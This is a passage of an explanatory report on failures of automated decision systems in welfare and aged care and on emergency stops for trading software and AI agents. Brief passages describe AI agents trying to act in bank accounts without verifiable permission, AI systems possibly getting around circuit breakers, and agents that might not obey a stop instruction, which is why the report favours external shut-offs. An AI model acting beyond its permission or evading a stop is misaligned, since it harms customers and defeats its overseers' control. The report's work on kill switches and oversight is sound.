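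The tax office then applied an all-or-nothing rule when recovering benefits. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share lost the benefit for the whole year. For example, a parent who received €10,000 and could not account for €300 of her own share would have to repay the full €10,000. Officials and courts took the law to require this, although its wording allowed a milder reading.

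Parents who went to court often lost because judges asked whether the tax office had applied the rule correctly, and it usually had. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld a strict reading of the rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019, and later acknowledged that it had waited too long. Even an honest parent with a good lawyer could lose under this reading, so a better appeals procedure would not have helped.

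Another warning had come earlier, in March 2017, when a lawyer inside the tax office advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her managers did not act. That August, the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about more than 200 families who had used one childminding agency. The tax office did not compensate them promptly, and the Ombudsman's investigation did not cover the thousands of other families in similar trouble. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, the tax office, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

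### How much was the software's fault

Law and management caused most of the harm in both affairs. The software correctly performed Robodebt's central calculation, a division by 26. People decided to treat the answer as proof of a debt and kept the scheme going after lawyers and tribunal members had objected. Software mattered because it let the government pursue far more debts than staff could have checked by hand.

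In the Netherlands, the model influenced which parents were investigated and made that selection discriminatory, but the recovery rule determined how much they owed. Under that rule, the tax office would still have ruined families if the model had been unbiased, though a different group of them. A proportionate rule would not have stopped the discrimination, but a parent who could not account for €300 might have had to repay only a few hundred euros.

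An audit that only tested whether the software followed its specification would have passed Robodebt. The accident with the late letters was similar, because each part worked. Auditors also have to ask whether the specification is lawful and what happens to a person after the software decides.

### Harm that starts in another organisation's records

Segeren and colleagues at Delft University of Technology looked for ways software could harm people across Dutch social security. They studied documents, interviewed experts and applied Leveson's method of modelling whole organisations. Their model covered two national benefits agencies and the ministries, supervisors and other public bodies around them.

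Many of these bodies exchange data automatically through the SUWInet network. Segeren and colleagues found that data could arrive late or contain errors, that organisations could define the same term differently, and that a change in one database could have unintended effects elsewhere. For example, one organisation might record wages in the month a person earns them, while another assumes they are recorded in the month the employer pays them. The benefit can then be wrong even though both organisations followed their own rules. If the claimant appeals, the second organisation can reply that it used the official record, and the first that its record is correct.

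An auditor who works for only one of the organisations may find nothing wrong. The Dutch government had created a coordinating supervisor for algorithms within its data protection authority, but at the time of the study this supervisor had no formal powers and depended on other supervisors to act. Segeren did the research as an intern at that authority. The Delft researchers suggest common definitions, regular contact between organisations that exchange data, and maps of how their systems depend on each other. They identified ways harm can occur but did not count how many people each one affects, and they found it difficult to set precise safety requirements for such a broad system.

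Australia had a similar gap. The Royal Commission recommended legal advice on the entire exchange of data between Services Australia and the tax office, and a joint review of their data-matching rules.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Since November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much home care the government will fund for an older person. An assessor asks about the person's health and circumstances and enters the answers. One algorithm assigns a funding level, and another sets the person's priority for care at home. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so the problems below can arise without machine learning.

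An assessor who believes that the result is wrong cannot change it. Early official guidance had promised an override, but the department removed it before launch, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. People made 989 requests for review in the tool's first months, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had closed 606 of them. It had changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92, while another 317 requests had ended because people withdrew them or had no legal standing. (The published outcomes leave 65 requests unexplained.)

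Reviewers changed 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This is a bad sign, but it is not the tool's error rate, because people with a poor result are more likely to ask for a review. The department could have estimated the error rate by having clinicians reassess a random sample of people, including those who had not asked for a review.

The Ombudsman began with individual complaints, and HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported in April that he was not directly investigating the algorithm that prompted them. His report of 26 October examined the whole system. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), its main conclusions were that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two Robodebt recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and opening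 them to review, and one on creating a body to audit them. The Ombudsman also found that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). In Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he doubts that the department understood the legal framework it had created.

Even this investigation did not measure how often the results were wrong. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions and more than 200,000 earlier assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, as EconoTimes reports.

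The department defends standard results as a way to share limited funds consistently. This argument has some force, since assessors with complete freedom might give different amounts to people with the same needs, and the evidence on human overrides of software is mixed. But if assessors overrode the tool for most people with a particular disease, the department would know which rule to re-examine. In June the government announced a priority route for one such group, people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were, as Liao describes.

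Assessors still cannot override the tool. A bill to let them do so has passed the Senate but not the lower house, according to iTnews. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee urged an immediate change in the law in November. The government has promised a review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027 and the results of an independent review in the first half of that year. The Australian National Audit Office lists the assessment system only as a potential audit topic.

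### South Africa's automated income checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with almost no money. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that regulations passed in 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the results of automated checks as final. The software looked for income in bank accounts and government databases. It could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for somebody else.

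The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, but some former recipients may no longer have qualified, so the fall does not show how many refusals were wrong. Roberts (2026) reports more direct evidence from the groups that challenged the regulations in court. They argued that a 33% error rate in the databases, together with the rejection of 99% of appeals, was a sign of systemic failure. If those figures are right, appeals corrected very few of the databases' mistakes. An agency should therefore not take a low success rate in appeals as evidence that its decisions are good, because an appeals officer who only repeats the bank check will usually get the same answer.

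A court can strike down a rule for everyone affected, which an individual appeal seldom does. In January 2025, the North Gauteng High Court found in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that the grant regulations had put barriers in the way of eligible applicants. It declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks, and ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income threshold and increase the grant over time.

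The government appealed, warning that the order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Much of that would presumably pay for a larger grant for more people, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of correcting the checks. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without a phone, internet access or digital skills. They heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The challengers had started their case in July 2023. About eight million people now receive the grant.

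### Decisions that people do not know are automated

People are less likely to challenge a faulty calculation if they don't know that software made it. In January 2026 Australia's Information Commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, but did not clearly explain how, iTnews reports. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any. None of the 23 had published a policy on the use of automated decisions.

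More than three years after the Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, the Attorney-General is leading work on one for federal agencies, but it is still only planned. The commission had asked for a clear route to review, plain explanations, and the publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. iTnews describes a 2026 bill on disability insurance that would let computers make decisions involving discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that these decisions would be harder to review.

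Disclosure helps most when it is specific. If the invented agency's refusal letter gives the income figure, the month and the source of the record, the claimant can compare them with her payslips and see that the wages belong to somebody else. She learns little if the letter only mentions that the agency uses automated tools.

### Random audits of decisions nobody appealed

An agency can find a repeated fault without waiting for appeals by auditing randomly chosen decisions. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is about 5%. A single wrong decision may be an isolated mistake, so auditors need to see several with the same cause. An agency that audits 300 decisions a month can expect about six with this fault in two months, and the chance of at least three is about 94%. At two hours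 per decision, this takes fewer than five full-time auditors.

The auditors also need evidence from outside the file, such as payslips from an employer, or they will miss false tax records.

Random audits are much less likely to find rare faults than common ones. If an agency makes a million decisions a year, a fault that affects one in 10,000 harms 100 people, but the agency would need to audit about 30,000 files for a 95% chance of finding even one of those errors. It can improve its chances by sampling more heavily where mistakes do the most damage. If it refuses 200,000 claims a year, and a fault affecting 1% of all decisions produces only wrongful refusals, those 10,000 errors make up 5% of refusals. A random sample of 59 refusals then gives the same 95% chance. Complaints may remain the best way to find very rare faults, especially if the harm is severe enough that many of those affected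 complain.

### A trigger for reviewing the whole system

Appeals can also reveal a repeated fault if officers record the cause of each successful appeal and someone counts how often each cause occurs. At an appeal rate of 5%, the hypothetical agency's ordinary errors lead to about 80 successful appeals a month. Suppose these are spread evenly across 20 causes, such as a misread payslip or a missed deadline, so that each cause accounts for four. The agency decides to review the system if any one cause leads to ten successful appeals in a month.

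If the monthly counts follow a Poisson distribution, a cause that averages four appeals a month reaches ten in about 0.8% of months. With 20 causes, there would be about two false alarms a year. The 1% fault would add 42 appeals a month to the usual four. If an appeal takes two months from the wrong decision to the result, the count passes ten during the third month. By the end of that month, the fault has harmed 2,500 people instead of 15,000.

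Counting successful appeals is not enough, because a single ruling on the law can expose a repeated fault. If a tribunal holds that an annual average does not prove a debt, the agency has no reason to wait for more people to win on the same point. Withdrawn appeals also need attention. The person may have changed her mind or given up, and a short phone call could establish which.

The people who run the system should not be able to set the threshold aside when the results are inconvenient. Once a review starts, it has to cover both the law and the software. The *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* describes two reviews that Australia's employment department initiated of the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which agencies used automated processes to cancel jobseekers' income support. One covers whether decisions follow the legislation, and the other is an independent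 review of the computer system. The Ombudsman found that cancellations under one provision of the law had been unlawful. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under target compliance framework* gives the subtitle of his report as *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*. Software that no longer followed the law could still have passed a test against the old specification.

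### Pausing collection and repairing every case

A review may take months, and a person repaying a debt she does not owe may be unable to pay her rent while she waits. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia neither start nor continue recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows it. If a fault may have affected other debts, the agency should also pause recovery for everyone whose debt is based on the same rule or record, since most of them will not have appealed.

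The pause need not cost much. If the invented agency suspends debts of €1,200 each for 2,500 people, it delays collecting €3 million. At an interest rate of 4%, a three-month delay costs €30,000, or €12 a person, plus any debts that become uncollectable. Suspending wrongful refusals costs more, because the agency would have to make provisional payments and might not get the money back. It could limit those payments to claimants with no other income.

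In January 2026 Indiana began using a new assessment tool to decide which disabled people qualified for care at home under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, and denials rose quickly. Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026) reports that the state paused pending decisions on 31 August, ordered new assessments for people with pending denials, and began withdrawing denials that were under appeal or had prompted complaints. Someone who had accepted a denial in February without complaint would not belong to any of these groups. Decisions resumed in early October. The state blamed inconsistent use by case managers and said that it had full confidence in the tool. A disability charity learned of the pause only after it requested public records.

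To reach such people, an agency has to apply the corrected rule to all its past decisions and contact everyone whose result changes. It should pay what it owes without requiring an appeal, and reopen cases even if the deadline for appealing has passed. Suppose a search of this kind lets the invented agency correct 90% of the cases:

| Response | Fault found after | People harmed | Put right | Not put right |
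|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle appeals one by one | 18 months | 15,000 | 750 | 14,250 |
| Settle appeals one by one | 3 months | 2,500 | 125 | 2,375 |
| Search all past decisions | 18 months | 15,000 | 13,500 | 1,500 |
| Search all past decisions | 3 months | 2,500 | 2,250 | 250 |

Finding an error late and then searching for everyone affected leaves fewer people without a correction than finding it early and not searching. But some of the 13,500 will have waited up to 18 months for their money, and a refund does not restore a home lost in the meantime.

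The search is possible only if the agency has kept a record of the data, software version and rule that produced each decision. If it stored only the final amount, it may be unable to tell the 15,000 affected claimants from the other 1,485,000. If the necessary evidence was never in the file, as with the fortnightly wages in Robodebt, the agency has to ask the claimants for it or cancel the debts.

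Corrections also have to reach other organisations. If a benefits agency restores a claimant's payments but the tax authority keeps the false wage record, the next automatic update may stop her payments again. The housing office may still have a fraud flag that it copied months earlier. The agency should get the original record corrected, send the correction to every body that received the wrong data, and check after the next update that the correction has held.

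## Stopping automated systems that fail quickly

Appeals and audits take weeks or months to reveal a fault. Share markets also need emergency stops, because trading software can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. American exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988, the year after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, and its counterpart for futures reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and by early afternoon the value of waiting buy orders for the E-Mini had dropped from about $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

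At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, although together they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and buy orders shrank to $58 million.

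At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed this pause to start when waiting orders were about to set off a cascade of further sales. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling for about six more minutes.

The pause did not cover individual shares. Many firms' software had stopped trading in them because prices had moved beyond the firms' own safety limits. Each firm had good reason to stop and check its data, but because so many stopped at once, most of the buyers were gone. Some shares then sold at stub quotes, placeholder prices such as one cent at which dealers never expect to trade. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades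 afterwards. Most prices were back to normal by 3 pm.

The market-wide circuit breaker never operated. Its first limit was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%, and under the rules then in force a 10% fall after 2.30 pm would not have paused trading anyway. Regulators closed several of these gaps:

| Start | New rule | Gap on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Five-minute pause in a large company's shares if they move 10% within five minutes | Exchanges had no common pause for a single share |
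| December 2010 | Ban on stub quotes | Shares sold for one cent |
| April 2013 | Price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent price, with a pause if it stays at the edge | The 2010 pause began only after a bad trade |
| April 2013 | Market-wide pauses at falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500, and closure at 20% | The old limit was too high and had no effect late in the day |

The causes remain disputed. The Chicago exchange objected that the fund's orders made up less than a tenth of trading while the program ran. US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake sell orders had added to the pressure that day. The timing of the recovery suggests that the five-second pause helped, but nobody can know what prices would have done without it.

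### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC described what happened in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's engineers were preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange when they reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 the engineers had moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

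A technician installing the new software in late July missed one of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8 am on 1 August, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them before the market opened at 9.30.

The eighth server then began sending orders continuously. While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse because orders carrying the reused flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the system. By then, it had turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 companies' shares. It had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

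The exchanges' circuit breakers could not have contained this loss, because they responded to each stock's price, not to how much one firm was trading. Only Knight could see its total position. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit in less than a second. A program that blocked further orders could have reacted in that time, which is too short for a person watching a screen.

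An SEC rule has required brokers since 2011 to have automatic controls that block orders beyond preset limits. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under that rule. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central market systems to test their software, plan for failures and report them. It does not cover most brokers, so the earlier rule would still be the main safeguard at a firm like Knight.

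### A model of faster crises

Neither event involved software that learned or planned. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory to examine what changes when AI systems decide whether to stay in a market or run (sell their assets or withdraw their money).

In their model, a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ, the system's resilience. Staying costs an investor *c*, for example in interest on a loan, and brings in *b* if no crisis occurs. Running brings in nothing and costs nothing. Investors do not know exactly how resilient the system is or what the others will do. If all investors can leave at will, they run when resilience is below *c*/*b*.

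Speed changes this threshold. Suppose a human who tries to run gets out in time with probability *p*, whereas an AI system always does. If AI systems make up a share μ of investors, a crisis occurs when resilience is below

θ* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

If *c*/*b* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 with only human investors and 0.3 when half the investors are AI systems. A market that can withstand the departure of 25% of its investors is therefore safe in the first case but collapses in the second, although its finances are the same. In the second case, a larger share of the investors who try to leave succeed, which gives the others a stronger reason to leave early.

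Better information makes investors act more alike without moving the threshold, so nearly all of them stay when conditions are above it and nearly all run when conditions are below it. If the data that all investors see are precise enough compared with what each knows privately, the same market may end with everyone staying or everyone running, depending only on what investors expect. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth small daily movements but make extreme ones worse, with crises that once took days or weeks unfolding in minutes or hours.

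Danielsson and Uthemann propose central bank lending or buying facilities that start automatically when prices fall by a set amount. If AI systems factor in that the central bank will stop the fall at 10%, a strategy that is profitable only after a 20% fall is not worth attempting. The authorities would also need a register of the AI systems that firms use for critical functions, and AI of their own that could query firms' systems for their likely responses to a planned intervention.

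Danielsson and Uthemann's model shows how speed could matter, but they do not estimate *c*, *b* or *p* from market data, so it does not measure the size of the effect. The assumption that an AI system always manages to sell is also doubtful when most investors are equally fast, since every seller needs a buyer. A guaranteed rescue may also lead firms to take greater risks, because they know in advance when the central bank will step in.

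### What a stop cannot repair

A circuit breaker gives people time but does not give a bank cash or reduce its debts. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, lists five sources of systemic risk that AI can make worse. The last column below adds an example of each.

| Source | Meaning | Example with fast software |
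|---|---|---|
| Liquidity mismatch | An institution may have to pay out money sooner than it can sell its assets | AI agents withdraw deposits within minutes |
| Common exposures | Many institutions hold similar investments | Similar models sell the same shares at once |
| Interconnectedness | One institution's trouble reaches others | A broker's faulty orders leave its lenders with losses |
| Lack of substitutability | Nobody else can provide a service in time | A bank shuts down its only payment system |
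| Leverage | Investors trade with borrowed money | Falling prices force automatic sales, which push prices down further |

They rank speed fifth among the features of AI that aggravate these risks, so stronger circuit breakers are only one of the tools they propose. They would also adjust how much capital and cash institutions must hold, change central banks' lending facilities, and update the rules against insider trading and other market abuse. Financial products would carry labels about their use of AI, and AI providers and users would have to bear some of the risk. Supervisors would need more staff, better computers and closer cooperation across borders.

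### Central banks' warnings in 2026

In her April 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a British parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. She also rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

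Breeden (2026) went further in her 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, saying that relying on a human to approve every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were sufficient. At the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

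Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, focused on herding and bank runs in a November speech, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that traders who use the same few models, trained on overlapping data, may react to news in the same way. Agents that manage customers' savings may detect signs of strain at a bank and move the money automatically. Suppose a bank can pay out 10% of its deposits before it has to borrow or sell assets. If worried customers withdraw 1% an hour, the bank has ten hours to arrange a loan. If agents that follow the same news control 10% of deposits, it may have only a minute to do so.

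Barr said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Unauthorised agents are a more immediate problem, since major banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) lists the safeguards he wants, including explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do. Asking customers to confirm every payment would remove much of the point of having an agent. A bank could instead ask for confirmation only when an agent tries to move a large share of someone's savings, which would also slow a run.

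In the US Federal Reserve's survey for its latest stability report, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, according to the Singapore news service CNA. Their concerns also included cyberattacks and a fall in AI companies' share prices, which a kill switch for agents would not prevent.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November said that recent incidents had illustrated how difficult it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank's view that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent works as intended. The Bank considers their use in systemically important functions limited so far and wants safeguards to develop as agents receive more authority.

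Its survey with the Financial Conduct Authority supports that view, at least for the firms that took part. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the detailed results come from 105 firms. Of these, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% with broad autonomy.

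According to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), three US regulators have begun asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, who monitors and approves the agents' actions, whether the banks can trace the agents' decisions, and how they can shut the agents down. The regulators are still gathering information and have not told banks what to do. Euro zone supervisors have asked banks to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, and one source said significant gaps remained at some firms.

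### Choosing what triggers a stop

A trigger has to react to real faults without stopping the system every time ordinary results vary. Suppose the invented benefits agency decides 500 claims an hour, 40 hours a week, and normally refuses 100 an hour. A fault then makes it refuse every claim. A circuit breaker that pauses the software after 150 refusals within an hour would stop it after 18 minutes, when the agency had wrongly refused about 120 people. Without the circuit breaker, the agency would wrongly refuse 16,000 people by the end of the week. Chance alone would practically never produce 150 refusals in an hour of normal operation.

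The same breaker would miss the 1% fault from the earlier example of appeals. Even if all the errors were refusals, the fault would add only five refusals an hour. Lowering the limit to 110 would not help much, because the software would stop in about one hour in seven with no fault and in only about one in three with the fault. Staff would soon learn to restart it without checking for a fault. Random audits suit such faults better, because auditors check whether individual decisions are right and do not have to infer a fault from the total.

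A useful trigger measures something close to the harm. For Knight, that was the total value of its unwanted shares. The Chicago exchange's pause came earlier in the process, because it responded to sales that were about to happen. The hypothetical agency could similarly pause refusals when the tax authority changes an unusual number of records at once, before anyone receives a letter.

### Ordering the stop and working without the system

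If harm can grow within seconds, the stop has to be automatic. For slower faults, the agency should let the person on duty stop the software without first proving what is wrong. Knight Capital had no written procedure for such an incident, and its system kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. A regulator may also need the power to order a stop, but it will rarely be the first to notice the fault.

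The switch must work even if the software it controls fails. With an AI agent, the safest method is usually to block its access to the payment system from outside, since an instruction to stop works only if the agent carries it out. The agency also needs to know what to do with half-finished actions, such as a payment that the agent has approved but the bank has not sent.

Some stops can be partial. If the hypothetical agency's software started refusing everyone, managers could hold back refusals and let approvals and existing payments continue. A trading firm could block new orders and still let staff cancel old ones. The safe choice depends on the fault. If the software were paying the wrong people, the agency would need to hold back new payments.

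When an automated system is stopped, someone or something else has to do its work. Suppose the agency has kept 50 clerks who can each decide two claims an hour. Together they can decide 100 of the 500 new claims that arrive each hour. If one claimant in ten has no other income, the clerks can decide the 50 urgent claims and still have half their time for the rest. The remaining 400 claims wait, so a stop that lasts a 40-hour working week leaves 16,000 claims undecided.

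A second computer system would be faster, but it may have the same fault. Khaleej Times reports that British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, an expensive approach that means running or rebuilding essential services on systems entirely independent of the bank's main ones. Breeden also raised the possibility of one institution taking over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. This would help little if both banks depended on the same AI provider.

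### Restarting in stages

Going back to the previous version is often the quickest way to restart, but Knight increased its losses by doing so. Before relying on an old version, the agency has to test it with current data and the other programs now in use.

After repairing the fault, the agency can run the software on closed claims whose correct results it knows. It can then let the software decide 5% of new claims, or 25 an hour. If the repair has failed and the software still refuses everyone, it will wrongly refuse about 20 people in the first hour instead of 400. The agency should keep checking the results for longer than the fault originally took to appear, because some faults depend on, for example, a monthly data update and would not show up in one afternoon.

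The backlog needs its own plan. The software might decide 16,000 waiting claims overnight, but at ten minutes a file, the 104 reviewers calculated earlier would need more than three working days to check them, on top of new claims. If managers skip that review to catch up, they remove a safeguard when the software is least proven. Stock exchanges have a similar problem after a trading pause. They usually reopen with an auction that collects buy and sell orders and sets one price for them, so that the first few orders do not set off another fall.

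### When a stop adds to the damage

Investors who expect a trading pause may sell early to avoid being trapped by it. Their sales push the price towards the limit that triggers the pause, which frightens others into selling too. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the market reached both limits and closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and cited the magnet effect.

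The American market-wide circuit breaker fared better in March 2020, when the pandemic caused a market crash. It paused trading on four days, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the pauses appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Some of the group's members operated the rules it was judging, but those rules also gave investors less reason to rush to sell than China's had. After a 7% fall triggered the first American pause, the total fall had to reach 13% to trigger a second, whereas in China only two percentage points separated the pause from closure.

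Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that AI systems could anticipate such rules and find strategies across several markets to get around them. They give no example of this, but their model helps explain why the type of intervention matters. Investors have a reason to leave early if they know they will be unable to sell past a certain limit, but a reason to stay if they know the central bank will start buying at that limit.

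Stopping one market can also move pressure to another. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares while other exchanges continued, so sellers could sell on exchanges with fewer buyers. On 24 August 2015, the newer price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With many shares and funds paused, they could not do this safely, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. Coordinated pauses can reduce this problem, but they leave investors with nowhere to raise cash.

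If the hypothetical agency stops deciding claims, it can shift pressure elsewhere in the same way, because people may turn to the housing office or a charity for emergency money. The agency should warn the housing office and the charity before a planned stop, or as soon as possible after an emergency stop.

Stopping a system may also be both necessary and harmful during a cyberattack. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) points out that taking systems offline to contain an attacker may interrupt an important service for longer than the firm's own disruption limit, with regulatory consequences. If managers expect punishment for any interruption, they may leave a compromised system running.

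Deciding whether to stop a faulty system is hardest for an institution that can no longer do the work by hand. Suppose an agency's software processes 500 claims an hour, and the agency judges that delaying a claim does one-tenth as much harm as wrongly refusing it. Each hour of stoppage then does as much harm as 50 wrong refusals, so stopping is worthwhile only if the software wrongly refuses more than 10% of claims. If clerks can handle the urgent cases, and the average harm from delay falls to one-fiftieth of that from a wrong refusal, the threshold drops to about 2%. An agency that dismisses its clerks to save money may therefore have to keep running software that it knows is wrongly refusing thousands of people.

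Clerks also lose their skills if they never decide claims. To keep them in practice, the agency could switch the software off for one working day every few months. The 50 clerks would decide 800 of that day's 4,000 claims, starting with the urgent ones, and leave the other 3,200 for the software the next morning. Managers would also find out whether the switch works and whether the clerks can still open the files without the software.

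## Deciding how much remaining risk to accept

Reviewers, audits and spare clerks all cost money, and even together they don't prevent every wrong decision. At some point an institution has to stop adding safeguards and accept the remaining risk. The AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to make this decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The Article provides no measure of acceptability and does not specify who judges it.

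### The wording of Article 9

Some of the wording is strict. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and control those they cannot eliminate. They must also test the system against thresholds they set in advance, so they cannot choose the thresholds after seeing the results.

Other phrases soften the duty. Measures need only be "appropriate and targeted", and providers may seek "an appropriate balance" in carrying them out. The Article also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, which may exclude some systemic risks. If 20 agencies buy the same model, for example, its supplier can argue that no design change would remove the risk that they all fail together. The agencies would then have to judge that risk themselves.

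Earlier drafts were clearer, but they differed. The Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The European Parliament wanted risks "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final Article keeps the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but omits "reasonably" before "judged" and the role for stakeholders. The duty does not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027, so courts have not yet settled how strict it is.

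### Four tests

The strictest test is to reduce risk as far as feasible, whatever the cost. The Commission has applied this test to medical devices. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) recount in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. A later clarification ruled out "economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that it was unclear where to stop, because one more measure is always possible. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

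British safety law requires organisations to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that comes from the 1949 case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. In *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that an employer weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may omit a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so it may have to take a measure even when the costs exceed the benefits.

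HSE has no formula for deciding when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits. Its nuclear inspectors start from factors HSE gave the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a factor above ten as unlikely. It also rules out using cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice without an alternative that is at least as effective. For example, if most benefits agencies already phoned employers before stopping a payment, an agency that did not could hardly use a cost-benefit ratio to justify skipping the call.

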